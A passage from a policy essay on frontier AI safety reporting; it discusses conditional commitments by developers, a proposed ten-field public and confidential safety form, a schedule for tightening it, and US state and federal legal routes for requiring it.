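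Organizers must also choose the minimum membership carefully. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, because 44 named countries must all ratify it first. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by industrialized countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the US withdrew its support, the treaty couldn't take effect without Russia, which gave Russia a strong bargaining position.

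A rule that required all six leading AI developers in G7 countries to join would give each of them a veto. If five were enough, one could refuse without stopping the others. Organizers might also have to make sure that the developer of the most capable model joined, but requiring a specific company to join would restore its veto.

No leading AI developer has yet adopted this kind of conditional promise for safety reporting, so its effect is untested. Antitrust law is another obstacle when the promise concerns pausing development. US senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defense bill (Gold 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

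### A one-page safety form

A conditional promise is easier to make when companies know exactly what they will have to publish. The form below has ten fields and requires much less information than the STREAM standard, but every developer would answer the same questions for each new model. An independent evaluator, such as a government AI institute, would hold the confidential answers.

| Field | Public | Confidential |
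|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and dates | Name, version, public release date and the date staff began using it widely | None |
| 2. Risk ratings | The company's rating for biology, cyberattacks and loss of control | Evidence behind close decisions |
| 3. Shared biology test | Score and margin of error on the same virology questions as every other developer | Answers to individual questions |
| 4. Score for concern | The score that would have changed the biology rating, published with the result | The same score, filed before testing |
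| 5. Version tested | Whether it matches the released model, and which safeguards were off | Technical differences |
| 6. Effort to draw out ability | Staff hours and types of tools used | Prompts and methods |
| 7. Outside tester | Name, payment, days of access and who had the final say over the text | Full report |
| 8. Incidents | Number and severity since the last form, including during internal testing | What happened |
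| 9. Changes | Changes to tests or the safety framework, with reasons | None |
| 10. Omissions | What is missing, a reason from a fixed list and a date for supplying it | The missing material |

Field 4 requires a developer to state which results would worry it before it sees any, which is also the main advantage of trial registration. Field 8 would have covered an incident such as the Hugging Face hack, even though nobody died. The organizers would supply the human experts' score for field 3 so that every company used the same comparison.

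The form should become stricter on a published schedule, with a year's notice of each change. In the first year, developers would run the shared test themselves. In the second, an outside tester would run it, and in the third, the form would add a shared cybersecurity test. Existing fields would stay the same so that readers could compare a company's reports over time. Organizers would keep accepting reports throughout to avoid the kind of gap that interrupted the US greenhouse gas registry.

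The next step in the schedule would be delayed by 12 months if fewer than five of the six leading developers in G7 countries had filed complete forms for all their releases that year. Organizers could use this delay only once, because otherwise a company could keep the form easy by refusing to file. If at least three developers scored above 90% on a shared test, organizers would replace it with a harder one. Developers would run both tests for a year so that readers could compare old and new scores.

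A developer using the form could train its model on similar questions, or make little effort to draw out its abilities and report a reassuringly low score. Outside testing in the second year would reduce both problems if the questions stayed secret. Even when reported accurately, a single biology score can't show whether a model is safe.

Who writes the standards also matters. Gallagher points to US accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it. The policy analyst Dean Ball has argued that AI changes too fast for lawmakers to write good standards into law. A law could meet both concerns by requiring companies to file the form while leaving its contents to an independent board with technical expertise.

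New York may offer the quickest legal route in the US. The RAISE Act lets the state's regulator consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so the regulator could propose such a form without a new law. California's SB 53 gives its regulator no similar power. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would probably prevent New York from adding the form. Trahan's revision could allow it if the state's rule protected people more than the federal one.
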